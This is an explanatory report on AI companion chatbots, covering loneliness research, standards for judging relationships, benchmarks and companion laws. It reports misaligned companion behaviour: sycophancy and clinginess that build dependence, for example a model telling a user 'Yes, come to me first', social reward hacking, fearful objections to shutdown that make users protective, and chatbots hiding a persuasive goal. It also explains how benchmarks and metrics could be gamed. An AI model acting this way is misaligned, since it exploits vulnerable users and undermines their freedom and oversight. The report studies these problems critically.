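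The evidence for the second half of that circle is weaker. The effect appeared when the researchers measured isolation with a single question, but not when they used a broader measure of social connection. In Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn reasonably suggests that social connection is a more stable trait. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. The researchers also asked about events such as breakups and house moves, but participants might not report a slowly failing marriage as an event, and it could make someone both lonelier and keener to talk to a chatbot every month.

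*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for an average of 12 months. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship later, whatever their original reason for trying them. Those who remained highly engaged spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing.

The estimated effects were tiny. More intensive use was linked, through less human contact, to wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower. The researchers measured in-person contact only at the second survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbots displaced friends or people who had lost touch with friends turned to chatbots. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned, and intensive users were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but they cannot know how the people who dropped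 out were doing.

### Experiments on loneliness

Experiments avoid much of this because researchers decide who talks to a chatbot. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), Julian De Freitas, whose team also ran the goodbye experiments, and his colleagues report that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), a research review, describes the relief as temporary and strongest when people feel heard by the chatbot.

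Chatbots' advantage over other activities seems to shrink when researchers look beyond a single conversation. In an experiment that Dunn described to the Association for Psychological Science, university students interacted with a supportive chatbot, interacted with a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those paired with another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you're starving and have nothing else, but shouldn't replace better food. The comparison assumes that people have a better alternative, but many of those who most want a companion may not be given a friendly person to talk to, as the students were.

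Companions aren't necessarily more habit-forming than other pastimes. De Freitas's *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This counts against the view that companions are inherently addictive, although three weeks with an assigned chatbot may not produce the bond or the habit that worries people.

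A chatbot can also affect how people feel about their friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including a three-week experiment on a representative American sample. By the end of the experiment, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. Most people who could choose between chatbot styles preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. The steering vector in the trial by Kirk and colleagues raised both sycophancy and warmth, so it would be useful to compare warm flattery with warm disagreement.

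Taking AI away is the most direct test of whether using it makes people lonelier. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked access to more than thirty services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their working hours and general emotional state did not detectably change. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered that survey.

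Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than companionship, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some people who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. If that explains the result, a chatbot can displace human contact without forming a bond or using manipulative tactics. However, participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up ChatGPT may have looked for signs that it did them good. The result also can't be generalized to lonely people who lose an AI companion they love, since they might feel much worse.

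### What users tell their companions

Nguyen and colleagues read what 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI had written to their companions, rather than using a survey that asked them to summarise months of feelings in a few numbers. The users' 114 donated transcripts excluded pure storytelling. The researchers looked for 14 behaviours related to overreliance and, separately, for 35 kinds of harm connected with the relationship. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of transcripts, and at least one harm appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%).

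The 63.2% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the two most common behaviours are what companion apps are for. Users treated the chatbot as a genuine companion in 58 transcripts and shared details of their private lives in 35. Nguyen and colleagues say that neither is harmful in itself. Emotional dependence appeared in 16 transcripts, or 14%. Five contained claims that the companion met the user's needs in a way nobody else could, and one showed a compulsion to return.

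Just five transcripts contained about 61% of the messages that showed any of these behaviours. This fits the finding by Phang and colleagues that a small group of users accounts for much of the emotional use of ChatGPT.

Transcripts can miss compulsive use, which shows in when and how often someone returns, and neglected friends, whom the user may not mention. Where the data included timestamps, half of the users' histories covered a few hours or less, so many of these were not long relationships. The harms ranged from anger at a chatbot's unhelpful reply to a loss of confidence in one's own judgement. "Dependency" also counted as a harm, so it is unsurprising that harm often accompanied emotional dependence.

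The users' accounts, which the researchers lightly paraphrased for privacy, are more revealing than the percentages. One woman was sad to be confiding in an AI because she felt she had nobody else. Another user found the conversations comforting but said they made them realize how lonely they already were. A man who had just told Replika that his wife was cheating on him was heartbroken when it responded by asking his name.

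One woman treated her companion, Alaric, as a romantic partner. Alaric had encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse, and she told it, "You saved me and helped keep me alive". She also apologised for not making enough time for it and worried that it no longer cared whether she came back.

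## What relationship quality means and how it can be measured

Relationship quality means how good a relationship is for the person in it, judged over time, but people disagree about what "good" means and who should decide. For example, the woman's relationship with Alaric may have been very good if the standard is whether it left her better off, but it was less good if the standard is whether she felt free to leave.

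### Five standards

A company, a researcher or a regulator could judge a relationship with an AI companion by any of these standards:

- Satisfaction: the user likes the companion and enjoys the conversations, by their own account at the time.
- Wellbeing: over months, the user's mood, health and daily life are at least as good as they would have been without the companion.
- Considered endorsement and freedom to leave: a user who understood how the companion works and how it has affected them would still approve of the relationship, and neither the companion nor its maker makes it hard to end.
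- Honesty: neither the companion nor its maker leads the user to believe anything false about what it is, what it feels or whose interests it serves.
- Human relationships: the user's relationships with other people are at least as good as they would have been without the companion.

Satisfaction conflicts with wellbeing when people enjoy something that does them no good. A student who is behind on her dissertation might love a companion that tells her every night not to worry, and then fail the dissertation. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people liked warm chatbots more than cold ones, but using them did not improve people's health.

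A company that aimed only at wellbeing could deceive its users. Suppose it decides that late-night chats are bad for people and secretly makes its companion duller after eleven. Users sleep better, but many would object if they found out, so the change does well on wellbeing and badly on endorsement and honesty. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues for AI that actively helps people flourish, accepts that the good life differs between cultures and individuals and that paternalism tends to harm autonomy even when it protects people.

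Honesty can also deprive people of comfort. A widower may like to think that his companion looks forward to their evenings. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) warns that users may believe, or pretend, that a companion really cares about them and so has their best interests at heart, which is risky to believe about a company's product. Correcting the widower every evening might spoil his comfort or might change nothing. The University of Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) quotes a Reddit user who says of a companion, "I don't doubt the reality of my relationship with her".

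The human-relationships standard can conflict with what people want for themselves. A man might stop having dinner with two brothers who belittle him, talk to a companion instead, and stand by the decision years later. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) describes what human relationships have that companions lack, including mutual self-disclosure, negotiation and sacrifice. Those are good reasons for him to have some human relationships, but not for him to keep seeing these brothers.

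Considered endorsement is probably the best single standard for adults, because it lets them weigh comfort, health, truth and company for themselves. It also separates people's immediate desires from the desires they want to have, as in Knox and colleagues' example of someone who would like a cigarette but also wants to stop smoking. The standard's main weakness is that a companion may change the person whose endorsement counts.

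### Socioaffective alignment

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, build a proposal around this weakness. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want or ought to want. In the conventional approach, people have goals, developers train a system to pursue them, and people's feedback shows how well it is doing. This assumes that the goals and the feedback are independent of the system. In a long relationship they aren't, because the companion influences both:

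companion's behaviour → user's wants and judgements → user's feedback → companion's behaviour

Socioaffective alignment means aligning AI with human goals while taking this mutual influence into account.

It is meant to prevent "social reward hacking". In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. A companion engages in social reward hacking if it uses social cues to shape users' preferences and perceptions in ways that bring it short-term rewards, such as longer chats or higher ratings, but harm the users' long-term wellbeing.

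Suppose a user wants to chat for 20 minutes a day but actually chats for 60. A companion could close the gap by ending the chats sooner or by gradually making the user want 60 minutes. In both cases, a survey afterward would show that the user chats for as long as they want.

Kirk and colleagues divide the problem into three dilemmas, each tied to a need that psychologists regard as basic. The first is whether a companion should give people what they want now or challenge them for their later benefit, which bears on competence, or feeling capable. The second is how people can keep making their own choices while a relationship is reshaping their preferences, which bears on autonomy. The third is how to balance AI companionship against human company, which bears on relatedness, or feeling connected to others.

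The proposal explains why a satisfied user is weak evidence of a good relationship, but it gives no test. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to distinguish a legitimate change of mind from undue influence. The before-and-after questions that Carroll and colleagues suggest would be more informative if people also answered them after a few weeks away from the companion, when its influence might have faded.

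### The harmful-traits framework

Knox and colleagues start from the companion's traits instead of the user's preferences. They count a companion as harmful if people are worse off than they would have been without it, or worse off than they would have been with a more responsibly designed one. Either is enough, which sets a high bar for companions. Suppose someone's wellbeing would be 50 out of 100 with no companion, is 60 with the one they have, and would be 70 with a more responsibly designed one. By this definition, the companion harms them even though they are better off than they would be without it. But Knox and colleagues also say that failing to benefit someone isn't a harm, so it is unclear whether such cases count as harm.

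They analyse four traits in detail and mention fourteen others more briefly.

| Trait | Likely causes | Possible harms | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| No natural endpoint | Software doesn't age, and companies want to keep customers | Users feel guilty about leaving and never get closure | The companion becomes more independent, or its story reaches an end |
| Exposure to product closure | Companies fail or change their plans | Users grieve after a sudden loss | Insurance or contracts keep the service running, or the company releases its code |
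| High attachment anxiety | Training for engagement, and jealous characters in training data | Users see less of other people to avoid upsetting the companion | The companion encourages time with friends |
| A tendency to make users protective | Designers make the companion lifelike by having it express fear or need | Users feel guilt, or make major decisions for the companion's sake | The companion tells users that it feels no distress when offline |

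The first two rows show that a company can't solve the problem of endings just by making companions permanent or giving them a lifespan. Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, died if children neglected them, which upset the children. Some Tamagotchis instead grew up, found a partner and moved out, which seems a kinder ending. Unplanned endings are worse. When repair services for Sony's robot dogs stopped, owners in Japan held mourning ceremonies. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) identifies a related risk, that an assistant makes users materially dependent on it without being adequately committed to their needs.

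There is some experimental evidence that people can feel protective of machines. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to leave a small robot switched on if it objected fearfully to being turned off. They worry that people might refuse to shut down a companion, even one they thought was dangerous, and call this the "empathic shutdown problem".

Most of the framework is still speculative. Knox and colleagues chose traits they considered plausibly harmful, drawing partly on science fiction. The list is more useful for deciding what to test than which products to ban.

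### A lonely child over six weeks

*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them, promises always to be there, and invites them back when they feel misunderstood. No single message seems harmful, but over weeks or months the child may come to rely on the companion at the expense of other people.

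The following history fills in that outline with invented details. Ella is ten and has just changed schools.

| Week | The companion's message | What happens in Ella's life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "You said lunch was lonely yesterday. Was today better?" | She chats for ten minutes after school, and also tells her mother about lunch |
| 2 | "I missed you today!" | She starts logging in before breakfast |
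| 3 | "I'll always be here for you." | She argues with a classmate and tells only the companion |
| 4 | "If they don't understand, come and talk to me." | She turns down an invitation so that she can get home and chat |
| 6 | "You're back! Tell me everything." | She hasn't told her mother about a bad day for a fortnight |

The five standards give different verdicts on this history:

| Standard | Verdict | Why |
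|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Good | Ella loves the companion and says so |
| Wellbeing | Unclear | She cheers up after each chat, but nobody knows how she would have felt without it |
| Endorsement and freedom to leave | Poor | She is too young to judge how the company profits from her visits, and she thinks the companion will miss her |
| Honesty | Poor | The companion didn't miss her, and the company can't promise that it will always exist |
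| Human relationships | Poor | She has turned down an invitation and stopped confiding in her mother |

Honesty is the only standard that a single message clearly violates. A strict rule against false claims of feeling would prohibit "I missed you today!" in week 2, although many adults would consider it a harmless courtesy. The other problems are visible only in the message history.

Suppose a grader scores each message from 0 (harmless) to 3 (harmful) and flags scores of 2 or more. If the companion sends Ella 300 messages that each score 1, the grader flags none of them. Adding up the scores would help, but a total of 300 still wouldn't show whether she had been harmed. Another child could receive the same 300 messages and still join a choir in week 3 and use what she had rehearsed with the companion to talk to her mother. Measuring cumulative harm therefore requires information about the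 child as well as the messages, and some idea of what would have happened without the companion.

Real transcripts have the same structure. Nguyen and colleagues found behaviours relevant to overreliance in most of the conversations they studied, but in only 9.8% of individual user turns, so someone who read a few turns at random could easily miss them.

### Benchmarks that grade single replies

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that lets researchers compare AI models. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built one for companionship, called *INTIMA*. They studied 53 detailed Reddit posts by people who had bonded with chatbots and identified recurring behaviours, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. They then had three language models write messages in which a user shows each behaviour. The test has 368 messages covering 31 behaviours.

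Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4 each replied once to every message. Another model, Qwen-3, graded the replies for traits that reinforce companionship, such as flattery, and traits that maintain boundaries, such as suggesting that the user talk to a friend. In all four models, reinforcing traits were more common than boundary-maintaining ones. Gemma-3 showed reinforcing traits most often and Phi-4 least often.

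Kaffee and colleagues conclude that models set fewer boundaries when users are more vulnerable. Their results support this better for some models than for others. Claude-4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users talked about love or friendship. But when users disclosed problems such as depression, Claude-4 and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries, while o3-mini set considerably more.

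Whether the traits are bad is also debatable. Kaffee and colleagues treat "I'm always here to listen" as reinforcing a one-sided bond, but Knox and colleagues recommend that a companion answer news of a social outing with "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back." Both lines promise that the companion will be available, and whether that is healthy depends on how often the user goes out.

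A single-reply test misses everything that builds up over time, including nearly all of Ella's history. It would also be easy to game. The prompts are public, so a company could train its model on them. It could add a stock sentence about seeing friends to emotional replies. It could also shorten those replies, since Kaffee and colleagues found that longer replies were more likely to show any of the traits.

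### Benchmarks that simulate a conversation

Newer benchmarks use simulated users who hold multi-turn conversations with chatbots. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to play four adults, including a student asking about homework and a recently widowed retiree. In some conversations, the simulated user gradually treated the chatbot as more human, grew more attached to it, came to depend on it, or did all three. In control conversations, the user did none of these. The researchers ran 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges with eight models.

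A judge model scored every reply on seven signals, where 0 means the reply maintained a boundary, 1 is neutral, and 2 and 3 are mild and active reinforcement. These are the averages over all conversations, including the controls:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 |
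| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 |
| Grok Fast (an older version) | 0.99 |

Even the highest average is only about neutral, but the averages don't show how the models behaved under pressure. When users escalated in all three ways, both Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash scored above 1.5 by the twelfth exchange, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. One Grok model told a user, "Yes, come to me first". Models from the same company had similar scores regardless of size, which suggests that companies can influence this behaviour through training.

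The main judge was also Claude Sonnet 4, so it might have favoured models from its own family. Singh and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 rescore everything. It ranked the models almost identically, but the highest average was only 2.4 times the lowest, compared with 7.1 times under the first judge. The two judges also disagreed in 10 of 24 tests of whether a particular kind of pressure made a particular model worse.

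That disagreement would matter a great deal to a regulator setting a pass mark. The control conversations averaged 0.29 under one judge and 1.21 under the other, so with a pass mark of 1, the average ordinary conversation would pass or fail depending on the judge. The benchmark is good evidence of which models reinforce attachment more, but not of how much reinforcement is too much.

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai et al., 2026) tests whether a model is a good companion, not whether it discourages people from treating it as one. Simulated users, trained on real conversations, share more personal information only when the model shows real understanding, and withdraw if it lectures them or rushes to solutions. Judges then score the model on ten abilities, including challenging someone tactfully and staying with a problem that has no quick answer.

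Across 28 models, the most common failure was offering warmth instead of useful support. Three models optimised for role-play ranked near the bottom. GPT-4o ranked second from last in both English and Chinese. Some users mourned it when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT's main interface, so people can evidently become very fond of a model that scores badly as a companion.

Claude Haiku 4.5, which was the most resistant to attachment in Singh and colleagues' tests, ranked only 20th of 28 in English on Liu and colleagues' test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well on both, so a model can set boundaries and still be good company. But if a developer optimised for only one of the tests, its model might do badly on the other. For example, a model that drew out people's secrets would be rated as skilful on Liu and colleagues' test, but confiding is also one way people become attached.

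Neither benchmark could assess Ella's companion, because Singh and colleagues left out child characters and Liu and colleagues removed minors' records from their data. The benchmarks' conversations also last 12 and 20 exchanges, while the most serious real cases developed over months. *RealCompanion* (2026) uses every message that ten people sent to a companion over months, but it tests how well models understand those people, not whether the relationship is good for them.

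Simulated users are becoming more lifelike. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the simulated user plans each message in light of the model's last reply, discloses things gradually and makes typing errors. But a simulated user has no friendships or sleep for the chatbot to disrupt, so these tests can measure only the chatbot's behavior.

Tests of how companions respond to people in crisis have a similar gap. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) simulated users with suicidal thoughts or plans and found severely harmful responses in 30–100% of trials on Character.AI and Replika, depending on the user and the character. The measure counts harmful replies but doesn't check whether the support was adequate, so a company could improve its score by making its companion say very little to people in distress.

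Companies could game the longer tests too. Singh and colleagues have published their scripts, so a developer could train a model on them. A company could also submit its underlying model for testing and then sell it with a clingy persona, a long memory and daily notifications.

### Usage records and surveys

Usage records can cover months of use, which benchmarks do not, and they show when people log in, how long they stay and what they type. Ella's would show that she had started logging in before breakfast and was mentioning her classmates less often. Researchers can also track the companion's replies, as Chu and colleagues did when they compared how three chatbots responded to users from week to week.

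Having people read every conversation would be slow and intrusive, but software can do some of the checking. Nguyen and colleagues found that open language models, which a company can run on its own computers, could detect 12 of their 14 overreliance behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up. They are less sure about behaviours that only a few people in their sample showed.

Usage records cover only what happens in the app. If a user's activity falls by half, she may have made a friend, moved to a rival service or become too unhappy to talk. The company also controls the data and can adjust the app to whatever a regulator measures. If the regulator looked for sessions longer than 30 minutes, the company could end each session at 29 minutes and send a notification five minutes later.

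In surveys, people can accurately report facts about their lives outside the app, such as how many friends they have, but they can only guess how their lives would have gone without it. Questions about the effects of AI require such a guess. In 2025, Vian Bakir and a colleague surveyed 1,009 UK users of AI companions aged 13 to 18, and two-thirds said that AI had no effect on their friendships, according to Tech Policy Press.

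People also stay in relationships they have doubts about. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 people who had used companions for between four months and five years. They distinguish between annoyance, a risk of harm, such as growing dependency, and harm that has already happened, such as distress when a company removes a companion. Their participants often recognised the risks and tried to manage them without leaving. Surveying people only on whether they still use or like their companion would miss this.

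A company can improve its survey results by choosing whom to ask. Suppose 100 people try a companion, 30 leave unhappy, and 63 of the remaining 70 say they are satisfied. A survey of current users would show 90% satisfaction, although only 63% of the people who tried it were satisfied. The company could also improve the results by asking right after a pleasant chat, or by having the companion ask, so that a critical answer would feel unkind.

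### Randomised trials

Of these tools, only a randomised trial can reliably show that a companion's design caused a change in loneliness or attachment. But researchers could not ethically assign lonely children to a companion they expect to cause dependence, and people worry most about relationships that last much longer than a typical trial.

Trials are also poor at finding rare harms. If 1,000 people use a companion in a trial and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), or about 30,000 people on a service with 10 million users.

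The choice of comparison group matters as much as the size of the trial. Knox and colleagues define harm using two comparisons, which correspond to two trials, one against no companion and one against a better-designed companion. A company could make its companion look better by choosing the more flattering comparison, stopping after a week while the novelty lasted, or measuring mood straight after each chat. Requiring companies to publish their trial plans in advance would prevent some of this, but a company could still test one version and release another a month later.

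## Rules on disclosure, harmful content and age

The first laws on AI companions mostly don't require regulators to measure a relationship. Regulators can enforce them by looking at a message, a notice or an age check. Fraser and colleagues describe three kinds of measures that lawmakers and companies have tried. "Locks and blocks" limit exposure to harmful material, through age checks that keep some people out and filters that stop the chatbot from producing it. Relational measures deal with harmful patterns in the relationship, for instance by switching a severely distressed user to a less emotive model, as OpenAI does. Accountability measures let people outside the company check what it does and act on it, through complaints, compliance reports or lawsuits.

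A notice that the chatbot isn't human is hard to classify. Fraser and colleagues call it relational because lawmakers hope it will weaken the user's bond with the chatbot. In practice it works more like a block, since the company sends every user the same sentence regardless of how their relationship is going, and a regulator can check for it in one transcript.

### New York and California

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*. It defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to meet the definition, so a companion that never asked unprompted questions about emotions would arguably fall outside the law, even if its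 users became very attached to it.

New York's law requires the company to tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, although it need not repeat this opening notice more than once a day. If the interaction continues, the company must remind them at least every three hours. It must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Fraser and colleagues write that victims can sue under this law, but the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) gives enforcement to the state's attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day.

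Character.AI's users averaged about two hours a day, so a typical user would see the opening notice but not the three-hour reminder. The law also doesn't define a continuing interaction, so someone who chats for five hours a day in short bursts might never trigger the reminder.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, requires a company to tell adults that its chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was. An adult who downloads an app advertised as an AI companion presumably isn't misled, so the company may never have to remind them.

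Minors get extra protection only if the company knows they are minors. It must tell them they are talking to AI and, every three hours, remind them of this and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. This provision doesn't seem to cover written sexual roleplay that includes neither.

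To offer a companion, the company must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users in crisis to help. From July 2027, it must also report each year how many referrals it made. Fraser and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that more than a million ChatGPT conversations a week are about suicide, so these protocols could matter a great deal.

The referral counts will be hard to interpret, though. Suppose a service has 800 million weekly users, of whom 1.2 million express suicidal thoughts. Its detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The service would refer about 1.1 million people who needed help and 8 million who didn't. If the company made the detector less sensitive, the count could fall by millions while more people in danger went unnoticed.

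Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal costs. They must show that the violation caused the injury, which is probably easier when a company had no suicide protocol than when it failed to suggest a break.

### Australia's code and Europe's Article 50

Australia's rules are based on what a chatbot can generate. The industry drafted an online safety code, which the national regulator, eSafety, registered on 9 September 2025. Age checks for companion chatbots began on 9 March 2026, according to MLex's *Australia introduces age checks for AI-companion chatbots, porn sites* (2026).

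The code applies to any "high impact" generative AI service, meaning one that could generate restricted material. eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) mentions AI companions only in a note to that definition. The restricted categories are pornography, other high-impact sexually explicit material, self-harm material, high-impact violence and instructions for violence. For each category, the company must assess in writing the risk that Australian children will generate such material on its service:

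| Risk | Tier | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | Check ages and control access before users can reach the service or generate the material |
| Moderate | 2 | Either do the same, or prevent the material and keep testing and adjusting the model |
| Low | 3 | No age checks or blocks for that category |

A companion app whose main purpose is erotic roleplay is automatically placed in Tier 1 for that material. Adults who pass the age check can still use it.

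Fraser and colleagues put the maximum penalty at AUD 49.9 million, but the regulator, eSafety, gives AUD 49.5 million in *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*. A company that breaks the code can first expect a direction to comply, and the penalty applies if it breaches that direction.

In eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, cited anecdotal reports of children as young as ten talking to companions for up to five hours a day, sometimes sexually. The code deals with the sexual material but doesn't limit the hours. A service also drops out of the "high impact" category if its controls make the risk of restricted material immaterial. This rewards good filters, but it also lets a companion with excellent filters and a very clingy persona avoid the code's main requirements. Australia's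 Parliament later passed a broader digital duty of care on 25 November 2026, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026).

Age restrictions also have drawbacks for the children they exclude. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a separate bill that would have restricted minors' access to companions. He argued that the state could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by preventing them from using it, the Bennett School reports. Fraser and colleagues think this objection is weaker against rules like Australia's, because children can still use chatbots with adequate safeguards. But they accept that some children will lose a companion they rely on, and recommend introducing restrictions gradually and with notice.

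Age checks also use age as the main sign of vulnerability. A recently divorced man of 45 who talks to nobody except his AI companion will pass one, even though he may be vulnerable too.

The European Union's AI Act has the lightest requirements of the four. Article 50, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, requires providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, but it doesn't prescribe a form of notice. Fraser and colleagues write that companions were a "low-risk" application under the Act, subject only to basic transparency duties.

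### Which laws reach ChatGPT

Most people who turn to AI for company use a general-purpose assistant, so a law that covers only dedicated companion apps misses most of the activity it is meant to govern. The four definitions differ considerably:

| Law | What it covers | General-purpose assistants | Notice that it is AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship | Unclear | All users, at the start and every three hours |
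| California | Systems capable of meeting a user's social needs | Apparently covered | Anyone likely to be misled, and known minors |
| Australia | Services capable of generating restricted material | Covered unless controls make the risk immaterial | No general requirement |
| EU, Article 50 | AI systems intended to interact directly with people | Covered | All users |

The two American laws differ in how they word their exclusions. New York excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed for" improving efficiency or giving research or technical help. California excludes only bots "used only for" such purposes, and people clearly use ChatGPT for much else. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is primarily a productivity tool and so falls outside New York's law. Fraser and colleagues point out that OpenAI's chief executive weakened that argument by announcing that ChatGPT may "act like a friend".

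Definitions based on romance would miss even more. A British plan would ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) criticises the plan because teenagers overwhelmingly use ChatGPT and treat it as a confidant.

### What the twelve state laws share

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington were due to take effect in 2027. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

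Every state except New York and Rhode Island adds protections for minors. These generally include blocking sexually explicit content, giving parents controls, and limiting manipulative engagement and emotional dependence. Several states also bar chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, and Colorado extends the ban to other professionals, including lawyers and dietitians.

The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses, so they seem likely to apply to general-purpose assistants. In most states, the rules for minors apply only if the company knows, or has good reason to know, that a user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to estimate users' ages, although Georgia requires this only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit material.

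A few provisions are stricter. Connecticut forbids companies from offering minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Oregon requires further intervention, based on clinical best practice, when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a referral, so repeating the same hotline number would probably not comply.

### Whether reminders weaken attachment

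Most users already know that they are talking to a machine. This weakens the case for frequent reminders, which would make sense if people became attached because they forgot this. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw that label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an instruction to hide its persuasive goal.

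| What participants saw | Rise in support for the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference to persuasion, to how warmly people felt about the chatbot, or to how manipulative they thought it was. People did notice the label, since 97.8% of those who saw only the AI label remembered it. It was probably redundant, because at least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI.

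Warnings about a chatbot's behaviour don't always work either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment that recruited 2,800 people to discuss a personal dispute with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human", and others saw warnings about sycophancy. The labels changed people's view of the chatbot but not its influence on them.

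Both experiments involved a single conversation and measured influence over opinions, not attachment. Longer-term evidence also suggests that knowing a system is an AI gives little protection. Participants in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues had signed up to talk to an AI, yet warmer models still increased their attachment on every measure, including how comfortable they felt sharing personal information. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, cites earlier research showing that memory and repeated interaction can create attachment even in people who understand that the system is artificial. Fraser and colleagues suggest that users may let themselves treat a chatbot as human-like during a conversation and judge it more coolly before or afterwards.

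In a February 2026 opinion paper, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that mandatory reminders could also increase distress in people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. This is plausible. The woman in the study by Nguyen and colleagues who was sad to be confiding in an AI already knew what it was, and a pop-up would have reminded her that she felt she had nobody else.

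No study appears to have given some users of a real companion app regular reminders and compared them with other users over several months. Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them. Until someone does, the case for repeating a notice every three hours is weak. A single clear notice is easier to defend because it is easy to provide and helps the few people who mistake the chatbot for a human. Washington's law also protects them by requiring companies to stop chatbots from expressly telling any user that they are human.

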